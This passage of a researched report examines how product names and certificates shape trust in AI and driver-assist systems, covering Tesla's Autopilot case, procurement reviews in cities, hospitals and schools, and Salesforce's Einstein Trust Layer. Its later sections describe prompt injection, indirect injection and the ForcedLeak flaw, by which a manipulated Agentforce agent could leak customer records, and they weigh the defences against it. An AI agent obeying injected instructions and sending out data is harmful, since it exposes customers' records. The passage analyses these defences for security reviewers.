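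Driving the Cadillac did not correct the false impressions. In the DriveAssist group, the share who wrongly believed that the system would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% before the drive to 62% after it. The participants had driven for half an hour on an easy road in good weather, so they rarely encountered anything the system couldn't handle. Singer and Jenness suggest that the pleasant drive improved people's opinion of the whole system, including abilities the drive hadn't tested.

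Recognising that a name is inflated may do little to stop people overestimating the system. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group as a whole still overestimated the system more. But these are group figures, and the people who recognised the name as inflated may not be the people the presentation misled.

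### "Trustworthy" and "reliable"

Some product names praise a system without suggesting what it does. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested two such words on 478 online participants. Each person read a definition of either trustworthy or reliable AI and then imagined three situations, in which a car's AI chose a new route, parked in a tight space or steered round an obstacle. The two groups read the same text except for the key word and related words, such as "trust" and "rely".

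The choice of word had no detectable effect on how accountable or blameworthy people thought the AI was, or on their confidence in driving or learning to drive with it. Average confidence in driving was 3.42 out of five for "trustworthy" and 3.50 for "reliable". In a separate questionnaire, "trustworthy" increased agreement with two of eight statements about automotive AI, that learning to use it would be easy and that it cares about people's well-being. The first result was barely statistically significant and, with eight statements tested, could easily be due to chance. The second resembles the finding that certification labels made recruitment software seem caring, but Dorsch and Deroy point out that their definition may have caused it, because participants had just read that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms".

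This doesn't show that flattering words are harmless. Every participant saw one, so the experiment couldn't test whether either word raised confidence compared with no label. The result is also compatible with the Autopilot survey. "Trustworthy" and "reliable" both say that a system is good, whereas "Autopilot" and "Traffic Jam Assist" suggest different amounts of work for the driver. Names may mislead mainly when they imply that the product does a job the user still has to do. If so, a buyer should worry less about a "trust layer" than about a name suggesting that nobody needs to check the output.

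### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla in November 2023 over its marketing of cars that could not drive themselves. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the case concerned the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

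In a later court filing, Tesla said that every buyer and user had seen "clear and repeated statements" that neither product made the car self-driving, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Tesla added that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor. It also argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

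The complaint about witnesses has some merit, since how a professor interprets a name is weak evidence of what customers believed. Teoh's survey is better evidence for "Autopilot", but it did not cover "Full Self-Driving". The argument from disclosures is less convincing, because nearly all the drivers in the AAA experiment knew they had to supervise the system, and many still believed it could do things it couldn't.

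After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found against Tesla. According to Electrek, the judge wrote that the names followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. In December the DMV accepted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

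Tesla had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It discontinued Autopilot in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). On February 17 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. By then Tesla had drawn up a lawsuit, dated February 13, to overturn the DMV's earlier decision against it. ArcaMax reports that Tesla wants the right to use both names again.

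The new name at least puts the limit next to the claim, much as the FinBot experiment did with its certificate. None of the naming studies tested this name, so it isn't clear whether drivers give more weight to "supervised" or to "full self-driving".

Customers have had less success than the regulator. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a group over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so for lack of proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court did not decide whether the statement was false. The buyers then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's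 *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

### From drivers to organisations

These studies measured what people think a product can do, but like the label experiments, they did not observe anyone investigating a product before buying it. An organisation with a review process has some protection against mistakes about what a product can do, because its staff can reread the documents, question the vendor and look for independent tests. Participants who watched the AAA videos could not rewind them. Regulators also police claims made to institutions, as the Federal Trade Commission did over weapons scanners sold to schools.

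Teoh's survey is the least applicable to AI product reviews, because a reviewer who opens the vendor's file knows much more than the product's name. The AAA experiment is closer to a real review and less reassuring. Its participants received complete and accurate information from a source that wanted to make a certain impression, as a reviewer does from a competent sales team. Reading more from the same vendor would not necessarily help. A reviewer would do better to list specific situations, ask whether the product handles each one, and compare the answers with evidence from a source other than the vendor.

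A company also separates the people who approve a product from those who use it. A driver is trained on the system and then supervises it, but an employee may know an AI tool only by its name in a menu and not have seen the warnings that the security team read months earlier. The findings about drivers probably apply better to these employees than to the reviewers. Even a sceptical review won't keep the name from misleading them unless it treats the name as a risk and makes sure that users learn what they still have to check.

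Many companies try out software before they commit to it, and a smooth trial feels like evidence. Among the Cadillac drivers who had received the cautious training, a smooth half-hour more than doubled the number who held a false belief about tight curves. A trial is more useful if it includes the cases that, according to the vendor's own documents, the product can't handle.

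## How purchasing managers and local governments judge suppliers' claims

Professional buyers might be harder to impress than drivers or survey volunteers, because judging sellers is part of their job. Khan and Hinterhuber (2025) tested this with environmental claims in *An experimental study on the susceptibility of purchasing managers to greenwashing*. Greenwashing means making a product sound better for the environment than the seller can show it to be. The products were unrelated to AI, but AI buyers also have to weigh vendors' own safety claims against claims that an outside body has checked.

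### Certified products and vague green claims

In December 2023, Khan and Hinterhuber recruited 465 purchasing managers from a commercial survey panel, nearly all of them in seven EU countries. One group saw pictures and descriptions of three products with green claims and no certificates, while the other saw similar products with certification logos. For each product, the managers chose one of nine answers, between 0% and 40%, for how much more they would pay for it than for others of its kind. Because people tend to overstate what they would pay in an imaginary purchase, the researchers reminded the managers to answer as if real money were at stake.

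The first product was a laptop for a new employee. One version came with vague references to lower energy use and carbon emissions, and the other had a carbon-neutral mark and a British mark for certified remanufacturers. The second was a pair of safety gloves, with either claims of unproven environmental benefits or a recycled-content mark and several safety and compliance marks. The third was copy paper, with either bold claims such as "100% carbon neutral" or the logos of two forest certification schemes.

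| Product | Average premium, vague claims | Average premium, certified | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 17.00% | 15.60% | −1.40 (−3.5 to +0.7) |
| Safety gloves | 15.13% | 15.45% | +0.32 (−1.7 to +2.3) |
| Copy paper | 14.96% | 12.92% | −2.04 (−4.1 to +0.05) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and the intervals calculated from the published averages and standard deviations rule out a premium for certification above roughly 2.3 percentage points for any of the products. A supplier whose gloves would sell for €1 million at the ordinary price could expect certification to bring in at most about €23,000 more than vague claims would.

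Khan and Hinterhuber had expected a larger premium. They cite research in which certification raised what consumers would pay by about 7% on average, and they reasoned that professionals would pay even more. They also read too much into the small differences they found, writing that managers slightly preferred the greenwashed paper and that certificates may carry more weight for safety products. The interval for paper just includes zero, and chance easily explains the difference of a third of a percentage point for gloves.

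The comparisons were also imperfect tests of whether managers would pay more for certification. A remanufactured laptop is a rebuilt used one, which some managers may have valued less than a new one. EU law already requires the CE mark on protective gloves, so buyers have no reason to pay extra for it. The forest certificates concern the source of the wood, whereas the uncertified paper came with a carbon claim, which a manager with a climate target might value more. In the certified group, 47 managers worked for the smallest category of company, compared with 26 in the other group. These problems could have hidden a modest premium for certification, though they are less likely to have hidden a large one in all three cases.

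A bigger gap is that no group saw products without any environmental claim. The managers also could not say they would pay less than the usual price, so the averages were bound to be above zero. The claims and the certificates may each have added about 15% to what managers would pay, in which case a slogan was as persuasive as a certificate and unscrupulous sellers could profit from that. It is also possible that neither added anything and that managers picked a moderate figure because the scale went up to 40%, which would mean these buyers ignored environmental marks when setting a price.

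### Ability and attention

Khan and Hinterhuber conclude that purchasing managers struggle to tell greenwashing from credible certification, but their own pretest suggests otherwise. To check their materials, they asked a separate sample of 211 purchasing managers how sustainable or greenwashed each product seemed. Most classified the products correctly, although they don't report how large the majority was.

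The question in the preparatory survey contained the word "greenwashed", and each manager saw at least one product of each kind, which made it fairly obvious what to look for. Managers in the main experiment saw only one kind and answered a question about price. The results most likely differed because managers could recognise an unsupported claim but did not think to ask whether anyone had verified it.

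However, the managers may have noticed the certificates but decided they were not worth paying for, since certified paper produces the same printouts. Some buyers also require a certificate from every supplier that bids, so it has no effect on the price. Alternatively, the managers may have distrusted the certificates. Khan and Hinterhuber point out that more than 400 eco-labels exist worldwide and suggest that professionals may no longer trust the lesser-known ones more than an advertisement. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it measured only what managers would pay. It would have helped to ask them afterwards whether anyone outside the supplier's company had checked the claims.

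Khan and Hinterhuber recommend training managers on deceptive marketing and the difference between strong and weak certificates. Training is useful for managers who can't tell the certificates apart. If most already can, a company might gain more from requiring staff to record on the purchase form who checked each claim and what they examined. Khan and Hinterhuber also recommend purchasing rules that make staff evaluate claims in a structured way, which is closer to this idea.

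Security reviewers, whose job is to look for unsupported claims, are probably less likely to miss them through inattention than the managers who choose a product and set its budget. But the managers often decide first. If they treat one vendor's own "trust layer" as equivalent to another's audited control, the vendor that paid for the audit gets no advantage at that stage.

### What vendors disclose when agencies ask

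More than 300 public bodies use the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet to ask vendors for information. Kuehnert and colleagues used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, to score the answers on 39 completed sheets on a scale of one to three. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether it was true.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods", and another wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten more sheets identified the type of data, such as public government web pages, but rarely explained how the vendor had obtained it or whom it represented.

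The answers about performance were no better. Besides the 21 sheets with no results, some gave figures that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so an agency comparing two such sheets could not tell which product was more accurate.

One reason is that vendors treated the form as marketing. The Coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, where a sheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and one vendor said they wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on their sheet. Some vendors answered questions about performance by describing savings, such as a 70 to 90% cut in the time needed to write a report. Some customers wanted this information. A finance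 specialist in one city asked, "how does it solve the problem?" and did not care how the AI worked.

Vendors also had more defensible reasons for saying little. Public-records laws can give competitors access to what a company tells a government, and small firms especially worried about revealing their methods. Many vendors build their products on another company's model and don't know what data went into it. A thin answer is therefore a weaker warning sign than it first appears, because the vendor may only be cautious or not know.

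When the sheets left gaps on training data and accuracy, agencies often relied on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, which don't fill those gaps. This resembles displaced scrutiny, in which a certificate replaces a better check, but these agencies had already asked about the model, received no usable answer and had no better check available. The certificate can still do harm if it makes the file look complete and nobody records that the original question is unanswered.

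The FactSheet could itself mislead buyers. In practice, vendors must complete one before they can join the Coalition or sell to its member agencies, but the Coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete and leaves each government to judge their quality. A vendor could truthfully advertise that it is listed in the registry, and a busy buyer could mistake the listing for approval. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the Coalition not to base its quality certification solely on vendors' answers.

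They also suggest, more favourably, that the sheet is useful because it opens a conversation. A privacy specialist in one city recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the questions weren't a trap. An evasive answer can also help an agency decide what to ask next. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and an agency could then ask who does the reviewing and what they look for.

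This is good advice, but there is limited evidence that agencies follow it. Most of that evidence comes from interviews with people who use the sheets. The researchers who conducted them had volunteered with the Coalition, and they did not trace purchases from the first answers to a decision. A conversation also requires someone at the agency who can recognise a poor answer and has time to pursue it. Kuehnert and colleagues themselves recommend combining the sheets with independent audits, trial runs and tests.

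### Who gets to look at a product

Whether a city has such a person on a given purchase depends largely on rules it wrote before it bought any AI. In the seven US cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, price thresholds exempted many cheap purchases from review. A director of procurement said the thresholds were meant to "triage risk" by dollar value.

Price is a poor guide to the risk of AI products, though it works reasonably well for buses and office furniture. One city employee used a free transcription tool that recorded people without proper consent and might have exposed confidential city business to the vendor. Another city ran a generative AI trial that cost $5. If only purchases above a certain price were reviewed, both would be exempt, while an expensive but harmless scheduling system would get a full review.

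The cities also differed in which purchases needed review. In one, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting IT staff. Another required every employee to request an IT review before buying new software. A third sent everything that involved a vendor, including donations, through a central review. Because of these different rules, the same product with the same certificate could receive a careful review in one city and none in another.

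Existing routines also influenced which questions reviewers asked. Cities with privacy programmes gave AI reviews to their privacy staff, who asked vendors about training data and consent. Employees in cities without privacy or surveillance policies were considerably more positive about AI for policing. One participant described buying a chatbot without discussing the risk of false information with the vendor. The question wasn't part of the routine and, as far as the interviews show, no mark had reassured anyone on that point.

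By the time of the interviews, between December 2023 and June 2024, three cities had set up a separate AI review, which could cover free and cheap tools that the formal process missed. One city's policy made this review compulsory. When a vendor there told the director in charge that information about its model's performance was proprietary, the director refused to buy the product. Reviewers in some other cities had no power to refuse a purchase.

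Vendors kept their systems behind paywalls, so cities had to negotiate and sign a contract before they could use the product. After problems appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. A buyer who can't try a product first has to judge it by its documents and a demonstration that the vendor controls, which makes names and certificates more important. A city could improve its position by asking for a test period before it commits, or for a right to cancel if the product fails an agreed test.

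After deployment, vendors often provided no evaluation of how well their systems worked. Four of the 19 participants said they had evaluated systems themselves. One department had to invent its own measures to find out whether a gunshot detector still worked, because the vendor gave it neither results nor guidance. Seven thought vendors should do this monitoring. That would save the city effort, but the vendor has the most reason to hide a bad result.

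Cities got some AI tools without buying them, because vendors added AI features to software the cities already used. Employees sometimes could not switch these features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Any mark or review that had reassured the city when it bought Zoom could not have covered a feature that didn't exist yet.

Johnson and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts and mostly spoke to people in larger cities. Smaller governments, with fewer specialists, probably review AI less thoroughly.

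### How many buyers test AI products themselves

Interviews can show how reviews fail, but not how often buyers test anything. The best figures come from US hospitals, which have used predictive AI for years to estimate, for example, which patients are likely to develop a dangerous infection. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses an official survey of hospitals, about half of which responded.

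Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% had evaluated at least some for bias. The share that had evaluated most or all of their models was 71% for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% for bias, up from 44%. After putting the models into use, 79% of the hospitals monitored at least some of them, and 58% monitored most or all. These rates are much higher than the city interviews would suggest.

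The figures probably overstate somewhat how many hospitals test their models. One person answered for each hospital, usually the head of IT, and hospitals that test their models may have been more willing to respond. Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had evaluated them for bias.

In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same 2024 survey but included a slightly broader group of hospitals. About 47% of these hospitals performed all three checks on most or all of their models with their own patients' data, and 33% performed none of the checks on that many.

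The survey also allows a rough test of whether hospitals check AI products less when they trust the supplier's name. Most hospitals buy predictive AI from the company that supplies their electronic health records, and the largest such company is Epic. If Epic's reputation led customers to skip their own tests, they should test less than other hospitals, but Chang and colleagues found that they were more likely to evaluate models for accuracy and bias. Hospitals that were larger, urban or part of a chain also tested more, and they are the most likely to have specialists. This simple comparison can't rule out that Epic's name reduced testing among hospitals with similar resources, but it suggests that resources matter more.

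Testing wasn't associated with reluctance to adopt new technology. Everson and colleagues found that hospitals with one of the three checks in place were 23 percentage points more likely than hospitals with none to be using generative AI or planning to within a year, after adjusting for size, supplier and other characteristics. Hospitals with all three checks were more likely to be planning to use it than already using it. They may have been taking time to test, but a one-time survey can't establish this.

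Since then, hospitals have bought a lot of AI that the evaluation questions did not cover. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with about 32% in the 2024 survey. Part of the increase comes from a change in the question, because the 2024 figure included only AI built into the health record. By that narrower definition, the share in 2025 was 61%, still nearly double the 2024 figure.

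The most common use was writing up notes from recorded conversations with patients. A note-writing tool is harder to test than a model that predicts infections, which a hospital can check by waiting to see which patients become infected. Someone has to compare the notes with what the doctor and patient said and decide which omissions matter. The encouraging testing rates for predictive AI may therefore not apply to note-writing tools.

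The survey evidence on schools covers requests for information and reviews of products, which are weaker checks than testing. For *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), CoSN, an association for school technology staff, surveyed 607 technology leaders in US school districts. It found that 56% of districts required vendors to provide information about the safety of their products. Fewer asked for evidence that a product's design was based on research or that it was easy to use. According to SmartBrief's *Teachers being guided not to use AI as standalone tool* (2026), the same survey found that 86% of districts review free tools before teachers use them in class. Many of the seven cities are less strict, but a review may consist of reading the vendor's privacy policy.

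EdSurge's *School IT Officials Worried About AI Adoption, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that schools often rely on vendors' own data and are not equipped to examine the software themselves. But when CoSN asked what states should do about student safety in AI tools, 55% of respondents preferred non-binding guidance and 24% wanted a list of approved options. City employees in the interviews seemed more interested in having a third party vet products.

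Some risks have little to do with the product. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, a company that later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faced fraud charges. Testing the chatbot's answers might not have revealed the company's financial trouble. New York City's schools now require vendors to disclose what their AI tools can do, which is useful, but the information still comes from the vendors themselves.

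Companies, too, report more checking than they used to. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% includes 24% that assess a tool only once. Such a process could range from filing the vendor's certificate to attacking the tool to see whether it leaks data.

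| Buyers | What they reported | Share | Evidence of hands-on testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 (Chang and colleagues) | Evaluated most or all models for accuracy | 71% | Yes |
| US hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 (Everson and colleagues) | Did none of three local checks on most of their models | 33% | Shows its absence |
| US school districts, 2026 (SmartBrief) | Review free tools before classroom use | 86% | Unclear |
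| US school districts, 2026 (CoSN) | Require safety information from vendors | 56% | No |
| Organisations worldwide, 2026 (World Economic Forum) | Have a process to assess AI tools' security | 64% | Unclear |

None of these results shows whether the vendor's certificates or named safety features affected the buyer's decision to test. If the hospital survey answers are accurate, trust in vendors could explain a general lack of testing in at most the third of hospitals that did none of the checks on most of their models. The true share is probably well below that, since small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test and often have few people who could. Certificates or safety features may also have led some hospitals to test less carefully. Asking hospitals why they left models untested would show how many trusted the vendor and how many had nobody to do the testing.

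## Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer and other named guardrails

Salesforce sells software that companies use to store customer records, along with generative AI that works with those records. The Einstein Trust Layer sits between the records and the language models that write the answers. Salesforce publishes both sales pages and technical guides for the layer, so buyers can compare what they might expect from the name with what the software does.

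Salesforce also calls the Einstein Trust Layer the "Salesforce Trust Layer" and, in a training course, the "Agentforce Trust Layer", after Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. An agent uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, such as looking up a record and replying to a customer, often without a person approving each step.

### What happens to a request

Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey* explains the layer through a fictional employee, Jessica, who answers customers' messages at a credit card company. When a customer asks about upgrading a card, a feature called Service Replies drafts an answer. It starts from a template and fills the gaps with the customer's name, address and history, along with part of a relevant help article. Salesforce calls this grounding, and it is meant to make the model answer from the company's own information.

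Retrieval follows Jessica's existing permissions, so she can't use the AI to see a record she couldn't open herself. This reduces the risk of leaks inside the company, but the customer still has to set the permissions and keep the records accurate. If a company lets every employee open every file, the AI can retrieve every file too.

Next, the layer masks personal data in the prompt by replacing it with placeholders, so the model receives "NAME_1" instead of the customer's name. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* describes two ways of finding this data. One searches for patterns, such as the number of digits in a US social security number. The other uses labels that mark certain database fields as sensitive. When the answer comes back, the layer restores the real values.

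Masking limits what an outside model provider receives, but it makes mistakes. Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* includes an example in which the software mistakes a ten-digit order number for a phone number. In another, the model can't help a user download an Amazon app because the layer has hidden the word "Amazon". Security reviewers will worry more about the opposite mistake, in which the layer misses a real name or number. Salesforce gives no rate for either kind of mistake in these guides.

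Masking is on by default for some types of data, and the customer decides whether to add others. According to Salesforce's *Access Models API with Apex*, developers who connect their own applications must also check that the layer supports their language, confirm that masking is on, and specify the language and region in each request.

The layer also has two defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes text that makes a model disregard its instructions. The first, prompt defense, gives the model extra instructions, such as not to give answers it has no data for. It covers requests that go through Prompt Builder, Salesforce's tool for writing templates, and two related programming tools. Salesforce claims only that prompt defense makes harm less likely, which is fair, since an attack can make the model disregard the extra instructions too.

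The second defence is a detector, a separate model that estimates how likely a prompt is to be an attack. Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection* claims "high accuracy" but gives no figure. It describes scoring the prompts that users write, but doesn't say whether the detector also examines documents and records that the AI reads later. Attackers can plant instructions in these too, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

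PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* adds that the detector is still a beta setting. PromptArmor, which assesses AI vendors for their customers, infers from the beta terms that Salesforce trains AI on the data of customers who turn the detector on. If so, a company has to give up some privacy to use the detector.

The prompt then goes to the model, which an outside company such as OpenAI may run. OpenAI normally wants to keep prompts for a while to look for abuse. Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* explains that Salesforce agreed to do this monitoring itself and that OpenAI keeps neither the prompt nor the answer. The agreement addresses the risk that a provider will store customers' data or train on it, but the buyer can't check whether the two companies keep to it. The model also still receives the data. Some regulations forbid that for certain types of data,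 and the customer has to know whether they apply.

When the answer returns, the layer scores it from 0 to 1 for toxic content such as hate, profanity and violence. According to Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API*, the application receives the score and a yes-or-no flag, and developers and customers decide how to respond. Salesforce warns that the scores are not always accurate, especially with regional language, and that a "no" means only that the software detected nothing. Salesforce lists six supported languages. In 2025, destinationCRM's *Secure Your Agentic AI Implementations Now* reported that scoring was always on for answers, but was in beta for users' prompts, where customers had to turn it on.

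Finally, Jessica sees the draft and can send it, edit it or ignore it. The layer logs the prompt, the original answer, the toxicity score and her feedback. The log is useful for investigating a failure if someone reviews it. The agreement that Salesforce calls "zero data retention" covers only the model providers, and the customer's own Salesforce system still keeps a record of the whole exchange.

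### Whether masking applies to agents

Jessica's example involves a feature that drafts text for an employee. Salesforce has turned masking off for agents. It explains in *LLM Data Masking* that masking slows agents down and hides details they need. For instance, an agent looking for accounts similar to a customer's needs to know about that customer. Many customers had also reported that agents gave less accurate answers with masking on.

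These are good reasons, but the change leaves agents with weaker protection. Masking keeps personal data away from the model provider. Without it, the first protection Salesforce names is the provider's promise not to keep the data, followed by the limits customers set on what their agents can see and do. Salesforce also planned to host Anthropic's Claude models inside its own network, so customers who chose them would not have to send data outside it.

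Salesforce's training material is inconsistent about whether the Einstein Trust Layer masks personal data in agents' prompts. *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer*, a lesson about marketing agents, says the layer replaces card numbers, phone numbers and addresses before a prompt reaches the model. In late November 2026, however, *Follow the Prompt Journey* still carried the notice that masking is "currently disabled for agents". Marketing agents could be an exception, but Salesforce doesn't present them as one. The notice is more credible than the lesson because Salesforce has explained its decision to disable masking. A customer could check its own system by sending an agent a made-up phone number and looking in the log to see whether the layer masked it.

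Outside specialists have also described the layer as masking agents' data. Härtfelder, in *Salesforce*, a 2026 article for the German technology site heise, reported that the layer replaces personal information with placeholders when an agent processes a request. PromptArmor, which assesses AI vendors, recommends masking as a way to stop a manipulated agent from passing on sensitive data. If a specialist firm can get this wrong, a reviewer with forty products to assess easily could. But nothing suggests that the word "trust" misled either of them. The cause may be Salesforce's inconsistent documents, or a settings menu that offers masking without making the exception for agents obvious.

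### How the sales pages describe the layer

Salesforce's sales page on secure AI describes masking without mentioning any exception, then closes by inviting readers to build agents. Another of its sales texts, *The Enterprise AI Agent Era*, is entirely about agents and lists automatic masking among the Trust Layer's safeguards. Salesforce's own wording thus creates a clear gap in scope.

Other functions besides masking also sound stronger on the sales page. The table compares the page's wording with that of Salesforce's technical guides, including *Trust Layer*, a guide for developers.

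| Function | Wording on the sales page | What the technical guides add |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | "prevents the LLM from producing 'hallucinations'" | Models can still invent facts, so a person should check answers in most uses |
| Masking | Replaces sensitive data "before the prompt is sent to the LLM" | Off for agents |
| Toxicity detection | Will "automatically filter, block, or flag the output" | Can miss toxic text; developers and customers decide how to respond |
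| The whole layer | "ensures every AI interaction in Salesforce is secure, private, accurate" | The customer is "ultimately responsible" for the answers it shares |

The first row may matter most for agents. Jessica reads each draft before a customer sees it, so she can catch an invented fact. When an agent replies to customers directly, nobody checks its replies first unless the company sets rules for passing difficult conversations to a person.

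Salesforce discloses the exception for agents. In *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, it tells customers that "you don't have to worry about where your data might end up" and gives the notice about agents in the next paragraph. Other Salesforce texts are accurate but easy to misread. *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns* and *Secure Agentforce with Trusted Services* both list what the layer does for agents without mentioning masking. A reader who already believed that the layer masks data would have to notice the omission.

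A footnote would help, and the reseller SoftwareOne includes one in its listing, *Salesforce Einstein Trust Layer*. An asterisk beside masking leads to a warning that availability "varies by feature, language, and geographic region". The warning doesn't mention agents, but it gives a reviewer a reason to ask about masking.

### What a reviewer could have missed

In July 2025, Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce that could have let outsiders steal customer records and that scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had fixed it by September 8, partly by stopping agents from sending output to unapproved web addresses. Salesforce confirmed the patches in a statement to Infosecurity Magazine (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*)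 and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area".

A reviewer who trusted the layer's name might have assumed that it covered this kind of theft, but the list of functions gave reason to doubt it. Permissions don't help when an agent is working for an employee who is entitled to see the records. The retention agreement applies only to model providers, and toxicity scoring detects offensive language, which a stolen customer list may not contain. The fix added control over where an agent could send data, which none of the functions in Salesforce's descriptions provided.

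A reviewer could have limited the possible damage from ForcedLeak by giving each agent access only to the records its job required, as Salesforce recommends. Reading the list would not have revealed the flaw itself, since Salesforce's engineers had missed it and few buyers employ people who could have found it. The main harm from relying on the name would therefore have been that buyers didn't restrict the agent's access.

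PromptArmor considers the control on web addresses a powerful defence but says it addresses only part of the risk. An agent that can use other software needs further safeguards, such as a person's approval before it acts.

There is no evidence that any buyer skipped a check because of the Trust Layer's name. The closest is a testimonial in *The Enterprise AI Agent Era* from Josiah Bryan, the technology chief of Precina, a healthcare company that uses Agentforce. Bryan says "we can trust Salesforce to take care of our patients' data" because Salesforce spends so much on security. That is strong trust from someone responsible for medical records. But Salesforce chose the quotation, Bryan credits its security spending rather than the Trust Layer, and Precina may have tested everything thoroughly first.

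Displaced scrutiny seems most likely at companies that already use the layer. Suppose a security team approved Service Replies because the layer masks customers' names. When a sales manager later asks for agents, which come with the same layer, the team already has an approval of the Einstein Trust Layer on file. Unless someone reviews the new purchase separately, nobody will notice that the masking doesn't apply to agents. The EDUCAUSE poll suggests that such repeat reviews are uncommon.

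### Why vendors build named guardrails

Guardrails help sell products as well as protect them. In *AI Vendor Race*, a report for the research firm Gartner, Lee (2026) advises technology companies to build guardrails "to shorten product sales cycles by removing friction for buyers". Lee also reports that the chief executives of these companies rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities, so the advice seems designed to give them a commercial reason to care about safety.

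"Friction" here presumably includes the buyer's security review, which a guardrail could shorten either by removing a risk or by making the reviewer feel there is less to investigate. Only the second is displaced scrutiny. Lee's advice shows that a respected adviser to the industry regards a faster sale as a reason to build guardrails, but it concerns real controls and not just names for them, and it doesn't establish what any vendor intended. A vendor that follows the advice will judge its guardrail partly by how quickly customers sign.

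Vendors have a good argument that customers are still better off with a shared layer than with their own protections. Salesforce's researchers trained the injection detector with help from security, product, ethics and legal staff, and attacked each version with automated tools to find its weaknesses. A city whose staff can't interpret an accuracy figure won't build anything comparable. Small customers might also have trouble persuading OpenAI to delete their prompts immediately, whereas Salesforce could negotiate that for all of them.

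A shared layer also makes monitoring and repairs cheaper. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), by two members of Salesforce's security staff, describes a system that watches what agents do and reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts, according to a summary of their conference talk. Few customers could run such a system alone. The figures show that the workload is manageable, but not what share of attacks the system catches, since a filter could produce 30 alerts a day and still miss most attacks.

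The disadvantage is that customers also share the layer's flaws. ForcedLeak affected every organisation that used Agentforce with a particular feature switched on. But a single set of patches protected them all. If each organisation had built its own system, each would have had different flaws, and in many cases nobody would have been looking for them.

On balance, the argument for a shared layer is a convincing reason to buy one, but customers still need to check for themselves whether their permissions are too broad, whether the layer supports their languages and whether masking covers the product they are buying. Salesforce can't make these checks because the answers depend on each customer's records and plans. Most take hours rather than weeks, so they are worth making even if the layer is very good.

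### What the advertised scores measure

Other companies offer named guardrails too, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Companies usually advertise them with a score. Salesforce's paper *SFR-Guard* compares the company's own family of guard models, some of which Salesforce uses in the Trust Layer, with four alternatives. These include WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that Salesforce tested as a guard. The table gives each system's average score out of 100.

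| System | Developer | Public tests | Salesforce's private tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Guard | Salesforce | 83.3 | 93 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 81.7 | 74 |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI and University of Washington | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 78.7 | 84.5 |
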